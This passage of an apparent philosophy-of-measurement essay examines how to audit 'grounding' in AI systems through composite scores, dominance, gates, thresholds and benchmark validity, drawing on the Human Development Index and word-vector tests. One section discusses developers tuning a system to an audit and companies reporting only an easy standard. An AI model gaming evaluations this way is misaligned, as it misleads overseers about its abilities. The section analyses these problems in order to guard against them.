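People use many words that depend on several criteria without agreeing on how to weight them. Whether someone is healthy, for example, depends on their heart, their muscles, whether they have any diseases, and more. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, explain how such words could work. In a given conversation, some ways of combining the criteria are unacceptable, but usually several acceptable ones remain. "Suzy is healthier than Bill" is definitely true if it is true on all the acceptable ones, and definitely false if it is false on all of them. Otherwise it is neither definitely true nor definitely false.

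Suppose Suzy's muscles are somewhat weaker than Bill's, and her heart also starts weaker but improves a little every week. At first she is clearly less healthy than he is, and eventually she may be clearly healthier, but there is no exact week in which she overtakes him.

If "grounded" worked this way, B would definitely be more grounded than A as long as every acceptable weighting gave causal basis more than 2/7. If some gave it more and others less, the question would have no definite answer. Other comparisons would be clear on any weighting. A third robot, C, with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, does at least as well as B on every criterion and better on two. So "more grounded" could be meaningful without a single correct set of weights. Calling a system simply "grounded" would be vague, both because there would be several ways to combine the scores and because no exact total would mark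 the point at which a system became grounded.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden also discuss the linguist Galit Sassoon's theory that different words combine their criteria differently. A person is healthy if they reach a certain standard in every respect, sick if they fall short in at least one, and intelligent if they reach the standard in enough of them. If "grounded" is like "healthy" and the standard is 0.5 on each criterion, B is grounded and A isn't. Quigley and Maynard's strong claim has this form, since a system must pass every criterion to qualify.

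Sassoon tentatively extends the same rule to comparisons, so that one person is at least as healthy as another only if the first does at least as well in every respect. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that this leaves far too many pairs of people unranked. A marathon runner with slightly poor eyesight is surely healthier than an intensive care patient with perfect sight, but under this rule neither counts as healthier.

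It is hard to test whether "grounded" is such a word, because in this sense it is a technical term that ordinary speakers rarely use. Supporters of an all-or-nothing core would say it isn't, or that it describes only symbols that are already about something.

### What happened with the Human Development Index

Development economists have long combined unlike measurements. Ravallion (2012), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, uses the term "mashup index" for a composite whose design has little or no basis in existing theory and practice. National income also adds unlike things, such as bread and haircuts, but market prices provide the weights. A single grounding score would be a mashup index, because criteria such as robustness have no equivalent of market prices to weight them.

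The Human Development Index combines a country's scores for life expectancy (L), schooling (S) and income (Y). Until 2010 the index was their ordinary average, (L + S + Y)/3. Since then it has been their geometric mean, (L × S × Y)^(1/3). Anand (2018) gives both formulas in *Recasting Human Development Measures*.

With the ordinary average, a point gained on one score always made up for a point lost on another, whereas with the geometric mean a percentage loss on one score is offset by an equal percentage gain on another. A country with a very low income score therefore needs only a tiny gain in income to make up for a loss of life expectancy. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, shows that the change greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*,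 the new formula valued an extra year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe at 51 cents of annual income per person, so a policy that shortened lives there by a year but raised average annual income by 52 cents would have raised the country's score.

The same happens with the robots. Raising A's causal score from 0.20 to 0.22 has the same effect on its geometric mean as raising its accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99, because both are increases of 10%. An auditor may welcome this, since it favors improving A's weakest score. But if a robot has an accuracy of 0.01, raising it to 0.02 makes up for cutting its causal score from 0.8 to 0.4, even though the robot would still be wrong almost every time.

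The economist Francisco Rodríguez defended the index by arguing that such exchange rates are irrelevant to it. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodríguez had also criticized the old formula for keeping the exchange rates constant. Ravallion is right that this is inconsistent. Anyone who merges scores accepts some exchange rate between them, even if they never calculate it.

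A formula with more sensible tradeoffs between criteria may still give less sensible rankings. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds this when it compares the alternatives that Ravallion prefers with the Human Development Index. People can judge these rankings because they already have some idea of which countries are more developed. Researchers agree much less about which systems are better grounded, as the dispute over text-only models shows.

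### Dominance, gates and ranges of weights

The most cautious way to rank systems is dominance, the rule Reynolds uses for his five features. One system ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. Dominance requires no weights, and changing a criterion's scale doesn't change the result as long as the order on that criterion stays the same. D'Ambrosio and Hedden cite a theorem by John Weymark showing that dominance is the only rule available to anyone who uses only rankings, treats all criteria alike, and keeps roughly Arrow's conditions but allows some pairs of systems to go unranked.

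The drawback is that many pairs, including A and B, can't be ranked. If results on four criteria were independent, one of two systems would dominate the other only one time in eight. With six criteria, it would be one time in 32. Correlated results make dominance more common, but a tiny difference can still prevent it. A robot that scored 0.95 on the first three criteria and 0.49 on composition would not dominate B, which scored 0.50 on composition.

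Dominance also assumes that a high score on one criterion is good whatever the other scores are. The earlier agent that interprets everything as (0, 0) has a deviation of zero, and nothing can disturb its interpretations. It could therefore score 1 for robustness and, if the auditor measures only deviation, 1 for composition, while scoring 0 for accuracy and causal basis. A robot that scores 0.45 on every criterion does not dominate this useless agent, and with equal weights the agent ranks above the robot, by 0.50 to 0.45.

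Gates solve this problem. If a system must have an accuracy of at least 0.3 before its other scores count, the useless agent is excluded. A gate on provenance would stop the formal interpreter from getting a high total from copied meanings. Ranking by the geometric mean or the lowest score also puts the useless agent last, but a gate makes the reason explicit.

A gate is different from giving one criterion absolute priority. Okasha considers a rule under which accuracy decides everything except ties, and rejects it partly because data contain random errors. If causal basis had this priority, a robot with a causal score of 0.71 and zeros elsewhere would rank above one with 0.70 and perfect scores elsewhere. With a gate at 0.5, both would pass, and the difference of 0.01 would no longer matter. The auditor would still have to justify a gate at 0.5, since a robot with 0.49 would fail however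 good its other scores were.

Once the gates have removed the unacceptable systems, a range of weights is often enough to rank the rest. *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* proposes agreeing on the lowest and highest acceptable weight for each component, then testing whether a ranking holds for every combination within those limits. For a weighted average, only the most extreme combinations need checking, because the difference between two systems' scores changes linearly with the weights.

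Suppose everyone agrees that each criterion should have a weight between 0.20 and 0.35. Robot C then beats A under every permitted combination of weights, though sometimes by only 0.005, and it also beats B, which it dominates. The order of A and B depends on whether the causal weight is above or below 0.29, and the agreed range allows both. A buyer choosing among the three robots therefore knows to choose C, although dominance alone could not have settled the choice between A and C.

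The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) recommends testing other choices as well as the weights, including how the components are scaled and which formula combines them. Dividing the causal scores by 0.75 reversed the order of A and B, and a test of the weights alone would not have included that rescaling.

### Leaving the weighting to the reader

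Ravallion contrasts composite indices with a "dashboard" that shows the components separately. A grounding profile that keeps its criteria separate is a dashboard, and a critic can object that it only leaves the weighting to the reader. Anyone who has to choose between A and B will in effect give causal basis a high or low weight.

Readers may also weight the criteria badly. If they count passes, they will give more weight to whatever the auditor measured most often. Quigley and Maynard measure single words and combinations separately, and do the same for deviation and systematicity, so accuracy and composition would each count twice. An unmerged profile can therefore favour some criteria without any declared weights.

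Still, a reader often knows something that the auditor doesn't, which is what the robot is for. Suppose A succeeds in 90% of ordinary kitchens but only 30% of those where someone has moved things around, because it relies on position. B succeeds in 70% and 65%. If a share q of the buyer's kitchens are rearranged, A's advantage is

0.20(1 − q) − 0.35q = 0.20 − 0.55q

A is the better choice if fewer than about 36% of the kitchens are rearranged. The buyer can find out how many are rearranged and choose without deciding how important causal basis is, provided the profile reports the two success rates separately.

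This calculation shows which robot is more useful to a particular buyer, who might choose differently for another building. It doesn't show which robot is more grounded, and counting more kitchens wouldn't settle that. The weights for that comparison are a matter of judgement, so an auditor can at most report which rankings hold under all reasonable choices of weights.

Many people who use an audit don't need an overall ranking. Boyer-Kassem notes that a scientist who can pursue only one of two theories must choose, but a teacher can cover both and a funder can divide the money. Likewise, a laboratory with both robots can work on A's causal basis and B's composition at the same time.

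## Who sets the thresholds and the target meanings

Critics can object that a graded audit only moves the yes-or-no decision about grounding into the thresholds. To report how many withheld commands an agent gets right, an auditor must first decide how large an error to allow.

The simulated agent missed by 0.318 on one withheld command and by 0.580 on the other. Its systematicity is therefore 0 at a tolerance of 0.1, 1/2 at 0.5, and 1 at 0.6. The tolerance can also determine which of two agents looks better. The supervised agent missed by 0.337 and 0.458, so it scores higher than the simulated agent at a tolerance of 0.5 but lower at 0.33.

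| Tolerance | Systematicity of the agent trained by reward | Systematicity of the supervised agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.50 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 |

An auditor who favours either agent can find a tolerance at which it comes out ahead.

With more test items, the threshold usually matters less for comparing systems, but it can still determine whether they are judged capable. In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips. To pass a task, an agent needed an overall score of at least 85% and no very low score on any part. The agents passed 31.72% of the time. With a cut-off of 75% they would have passed 53.86% of the time, and with 95% only 7.38%. The ranking of the agents changed much less, and for cut-offs from 75% to 90% its correlation with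 the ranking at 85% was at least 0.94.

### An audit of word vectors

Quigley and Maynard's other audit shows how many choices like this a single profile can contain. It tests word2vec, a set of word vectors trained on Google News articles. The audited version has 43,981 words, each with a vector of 300 numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions.

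Quigley and Maynard measured accuracy on single words by comparing the vectors with two collections of human ratings. People rated how related two words are for MEN and how similar they are for SimLex-999. "Coffee" and "cup" are related but not similar, while "cup" and "mug" are both related and similar.

Human ratings and angles between vectors are on different scales, so the comparison uses ranks. Suppose two words' vectors are more alike than those of 90% of the other pairs, but people rated the words more related than only 70% of the other pairs. The error for that pair is 0.20. A word's error is the average error of the pairs that contain it, and the tolerance is 0.20.

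On MEN, 77.9% of the words are within the tolerance, compared with 54.9% on SimLex. An auditor who required three-quarters of the words to pass would therefore pass the vectors on MEN and fail the same vectors on SimLex. An auditor who looked only at the median error, which is 0.138 on MEN and 0.186 on SimLex, would pass them on both.

The percentages are also hard to interpret because Quigley and Maynard do not say what chance would produce. If the two sets of ranks were unrelated, a word in one pair would fall within the tolerance 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). For a word in two unrelated pairs, the figure would be 24%. A score of 54.9% is better than chance, but by less than it might seem.

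For phrases, they added the vectors of an adjective and a noun. The result for "big house" should be closest to a phrase with a synonym ("large house"), then one with an opposite ("small house"), then one with an unrelated adjective. Three phrases form three pairs, so the share of pairs in the wrong order can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The tolerance was 0.25, so only a perfect order passed. Of the phrases they held back for testing, 41.0% passed, compared with 17% for random guessing.

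But the average share of pairs in the wrong order was 0.197, almost exactly a third of the 59.0% failure rate, so nearly every failed phrase must have had just one of its three pairs in the wrong order. With a tolerance of 1/3, more than 99% of the phrases would have passed, but half would also have passed by random guessing.

Quigley and Maynard took the synonyms and opposites from WordNet, a dictionary database, and don't know whether the phrases appeared in the training articles. They also supplied the rule for adding vectors, so the scores aren't evidence that word2vec itself combines words.

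The robustness test added typing errors to two-word phrases. In 86.8% of cases, a single error turned a word into a string outside the vocabulary, which Quigley and Maynard then dropped. They measured how far the phrase's vector turned, on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal. The median was 0.241 after one error, about what we would expect from losing one of two nearly unrelated words. After three errors it was 0.245, so the last two added almost nothing to the measured change.

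However, the median excludes the 62% of phrases that had no words left by then. Counting each of them as a maximal change raises the median from 0.245 to 1.0. Readers need to know both that most phrases became uninterpretable and that the rest changed by about as much as they would after one error.

The last choice is which mechanism to switch off. When comparing two pairs of words, the vectors matched human ratings of which pair was more related 78.7% of the time. When Quigley and Maynard shuffled the vectors among the words, agreement fell to 49.5%, an effect of 0.292. When they removed the ten directions in which the vectors vary most, it fell only to 74.3%, an effect of 0.044. The threshold was 0.10, so the first mechanism passes and the second fails.

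These two results are compatible because they concern different mechanisms. Scrambling destroys everything the vectors convey about particular words, while removing ten directions leaves 290 others. An auditor would mislead readers only by reporting a single causal contribution without saying what they had removed.

### Thresholds and the cost of error

Quigley and Maynard hold that an auditor should justify each threshold by the consequences of error and fix it before seeing the results. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner had already pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough based on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers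 call this the problem of inductive risk.

Suppose that passing an inadequate robot does harm F, failing an adequate one does harm R, and p is the probability that the robot is adequate. Passing it has an expected harm of (1 − p)F, and failing it has an expected harm of pR. It is therefore better to pass the robot if

p > F / (F + R)

For a robot that fetches mugs, a false pass and a false fail might be equally bad, so a probability above 50% is enough to pass. For a robot that hands out medicine, a false pass might be 99 times as bad as a false fail, so the probability should be above 99%.

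Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Reporting a profile without pass marks follows the same advice. But Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists also have to make such decisions much earlier. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to decide whether to classify borderline growths as tumours before anyone could calculate a cancer rate. Quigley and Maynard had to decide what to do with phrases that had no recognizable words before they could report a median. Leaving out pass marks reduces the auditor's influence but can't remove it.

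Sometimes the task itself suggests a threshold. In the agent's flat world, all meanings are at least one unit apart, so a point less than 0.5 from the right answer is always closer to it than to any other meaning. The agent's interpretation of RED WEST is 0.580 from the right point but only 0.548 from the red landmark. With a tolerance of 0.6, the agent would pass RED WEST even though it stopped closer to the meaning of RED. This is a reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.6 that doesn't depend on which agent benefits.

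Human performance can also provide a threshold. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test for Chinese medical language models, doctors answered 285 cases, and other doctors graded their answers with the checklists used for the models' answers. The threshold is the average score, rounded to 10. The test's designers warn that it is not a universal threshold for clinical safety. Because it is an average, many of the doctors' own answers must have scored below it.

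The education researcher Gene Glass thought that no method of setting a pass mark could avoid being arbitrary. *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976) describes two questions that test the same reading skill. Among second-grade pupils, 88% could pick out the word "girl" but only 56% could pick out "firm". A pass mark of 8 out of 10 would therefore be easy or hard to reach depending on which words the examiner chose. Glass also considered setting pass marks by how much harm errors do, but objected that someone must also judge that harm, for example how bad it is to fail a student who would have graduated from college. He concluded that it is safer to judge whether performance has gone up or down.

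According to NCME's *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods 1* (2025), a training text on educational measurement, other specialists replied that pass marks need not be arbitrary in the sense of capricious. An examiner who gives reasons for a pass mark has still made a judgement, but others can challenge those reasons. Glass's advice works well for an engineer who wants to know whether a repair helped. It is less useful to a hospital deciding whether to use a robot at all. He also admits that someone still has to decide how large a decline is acceptable.

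The consequences of each kind of error can guide the choice of threshold, as in screening exam questions. *Automated item evaluation* (2026) tested a model that flags bad questions before they reach human reviewers. With a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the model caught 90% of the bad questions but cleared only 42% of the good ones. The lower threshold may be sensible when a computer writes the questions, because replacing a good question takes far less work than reviewing a bad one.

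Fixing a threshold in advance prevents auditors from choosing the one that gives the result they want, but it doesn't make the threshold a good one. Quigley and Maynard fixed the tolerance for phrases at 0.25 before seeing the results, but only reporting the pass rate at every tolerance would have revealed its jump from 41% to over 99%.

Curves like this let readers apply their own thresholds, but they still depend on the auditor's standard. To apply a different standard, critics need the system's response to each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should publish results at this level of detail. For example, critics can calculate the distance between the agent's version of RED WEST and the red landmark only because the audit includes the coordinates.

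### Standards and thermometers

Quigley and Maynard answer worries about the auditor's standard by arguing that changing it changes the profile but not the system. They compare this to thermometer scales, which the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang studied in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Switching a thermometer from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the reading from 20 to 68 degrees but doesn't warm the room. Likewise, the word vectors were the same whether the auditors used MEN or SimLex. Any two auditors who make the same declarations should also get the same results, apart from sampling error, whatever they think of the system.

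The comparison with temperature scales is imperfect. A formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but no formula converts a MEN score into a SimLex score, because MEN measures relatedness and SimLex measures similarity. A system can do well on one without doing well on the other.

An earlier stage in Chang's history is a closer parallel. Instrument makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water on thermometers as 0 and 100 and divided the space between them evenly. But when a mercury thermometer showed 50, one filled with alcohol showed about 44. Nobody could check either reading against the true temperature, because thermometers were the only way to measure it. In the 1840s, Victor Regnault instead tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he varied how he built them, and found that air thermometers agreed best. This was a good reason to prefer them, although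 it didn't prove that they showed the true temperature.

Auditors could test standards for grounding in a similar way. They could check whether ratings from a new group of people agree with the old ones, and whether a system that matches the ratings also does better at a task people use words for, such as finding the right document.

Changing the standard leaves the system unchanged even when the new standard is absurd, so the lack of change is no evidence that a standard is right. If an auditor declared that RED means (0, 0), the agent's error on that word would rise from 0.056 to 11.3. Every auditor who used this standard would get the same number, and the agent would not have changed.

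Quigley and Maynard's more realistic example is Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea whose speakers describe colours by comparison with objects. An audit based on English colour words could give a fluent speaker a low score for accuracy. Quigley and Maynard write that such differences may affect what an audit measures without changing the degree of grounding. That is plausible for the speaker, but it assumes that she has a degree of grounding apart from any particular standard. Their audit measures only agreement with a declared standard, so they would need a further argument to show which standard reveals how well grounded she is.

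### Idioms, vague words and disputed meanings

Idioms need their own rules of combination, and they also make a single accuracy score depend on the mix of phrases in the test. If a robot understands 95% of ordinary phrases and 20% of idioms, its accuracy is 87.5% when idioms make up a tenth of the test and 80% when they make up a fifth. Quigley and Maynard recommend reporting results separately for each kind of expression. Separate results don't help with a new phrase such as "purple Tuesday", which might have several reasonable interpretations, so the auditor has to declare which ones to accept.

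Vague words have no exact boundary for the standard to copy. Suppose speakers put the boundary for a tall man anywhere between 180 and 190 centimetres. If the auditor puts it at 185, a robot that puts it at 183 will be marked wrong about a man of 184 centimetres, even though many speakers would agree with the robot. An auditor who accepts any boundary in the range avoids this mistake and can still fail a robot that puts the boundary at 170.

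But the auditor then has to look at the robot's answers together. If the robot says that a 184-centimetre man is tall and a 186-centimetre man is not, each answer is acceptable by itself, but no boundary makes both correct.

Social meanings are harder because people may disagree about what counts as a commitment. Suppose 60% of a community think that "I'll try to come" is a commitment and 40% think it isn't. A robot that always treats it as a commitment is right by the majority's standard and wrong by the minority's. A score of 60% would make the robot look unreliable, although it is consistent.

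Quigley and Maynard suggest reporting such results separately for each perspective. Separate reporting shows the disagreement but doesn't determine how the robot should respond when someone says the sentence. The robot could ask what the speaker meant, and an audit that allowed for such questions would have to measure its interpretation at the end of the conversation instead of its first guess.

The auditor also needs evidence that each perspective belongs to a real group of speakers. Otherwise, a developer could defend any mistake by inventing a perspective from which it is correct.

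### Easy standards and systems tuned to the test

A company that audits its own product has a reason to choose an easy standard. If its word vectors do better on MEN than on SimLex, it can report only the MEN result. Declaring the standard helps readers who know that SimLex exists and how it differs from MEN, but not a buyer who sees only the word "passed". *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that companies' incentive to influence test design grows as more depends on the results, and recommends independent institutions and protected test questions.

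Protected questions also guard against tuning. If developers trained the simulated agent on all eight commands, it could pass RED WEST without having learned to combine words. The auditor would then need new commands, but two colours and four directions allow only eight commands of that form.

Requiring a selection history would not necessarily expose the tuning. If developers keep whatever raises the audit score, training has selected those mechanisms for success on the audit. The tuned agent might even have better evidence of selection than an agent whose developers had never seen the test. To prevent this, the auditor has to define success over a wider population of commands than those in the test, and then test the agent on a fresh sample from it.

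### How often benchmark designers justify their choices

AI researchers already make many of these choices when they design benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

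Agreement about a concept in general terms may leave the most important choices open. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, compared five benchmarks for harmful answers, all of which take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark consists of a set of prompts and a scorer, which is an AI judge with instructions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected answers from 13 models and gave the same answers to every scorer. For one set of prompts, the share of answers that counted as unsafe was:

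| Scorer | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | 45% |
| HarmEval | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer to a forbidden question as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer checks for specific harmful details. Either rule could suit some purpose, but a reader who saw only "97% unsafe" would get a very different impression of the same answers than one who saw only "12% unsafe". The benchmarks ranked models most similarly for concrete harms such as fraud, and agreed less about privacy, political campaigning and hate, where people also disagree more about what counts as harm.

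*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem when it tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did.

In one question from a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that is bad at reasoning. The test's rankings of models were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that one is bad, because a concept such as safety may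 have several parts. An audit of grounding has the same difficulty if two standards for "meaning" disagree.

Some thresholds come from other fields with little justification. Researchers often call agreement between two judges "substantial" if it is above 0.61 on kappa, a measure that corrects for chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that this label was designed for human raters in behavioural science and has no special authority for AI judges. It is more informative to compare an AI judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agreement on scores for parts of a task was 0.628 between the AI judge and human raters, and 0.642 among the human raters.

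Other researchers say openly that they have no deep justification for their thresholds. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), which proposes checks on studies of benchmark validity, describes its threshold of 0.02 as an engineering choice and tests nearby values. Readers can then see which conclusions depend on the threshold, though these tests don't show that 0.02 is correct.

### The same choices in a binary test

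A binary test of grounding also requires target meanings and thresholds, even if nobody states them. In Bender and Koller's story, the octopus fails because it can't help A fight off a bear. But Bender and Koller don't say how many emergencies it would have to handle to pass, or how good its advice would have to be, given that many English speakers would also give poor advice about bears.

The Turing test shows how much the choice of threshold matters. In 1950, Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. In 2014, organizers at the University of Reading turned this prediction into a pass mark of 30% and announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed because it fooled 33% of the judges. Harnad's standard requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person over a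 lifetime, so the same conversations would be almost no evidence of meeting it.

According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Turing test results depend heavily on subjective interpretation, whereas benchmark metrics remove the ambiguity of human judgement. The example of the five safety scorers suggests that metrics instead move much of the judgement to an earlier stage, when someone decides what to count. The test in *The next question after Turing's question* (2025) uses several criteria but still has a pass mark, 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 3.

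The objection is right that an audit doesn't eliminate yes-or-no decisions, but it applies at least as strongly to a binary test. A report that the agent is "not grounded" also doesn't give critics the errors they would need to apply a different tolerance. With an audit, someone who thinks that 0.5 is too generous for the simulated agent can look up its errors and apply a tolerance of 0.3, at which it fails both withheld commands.
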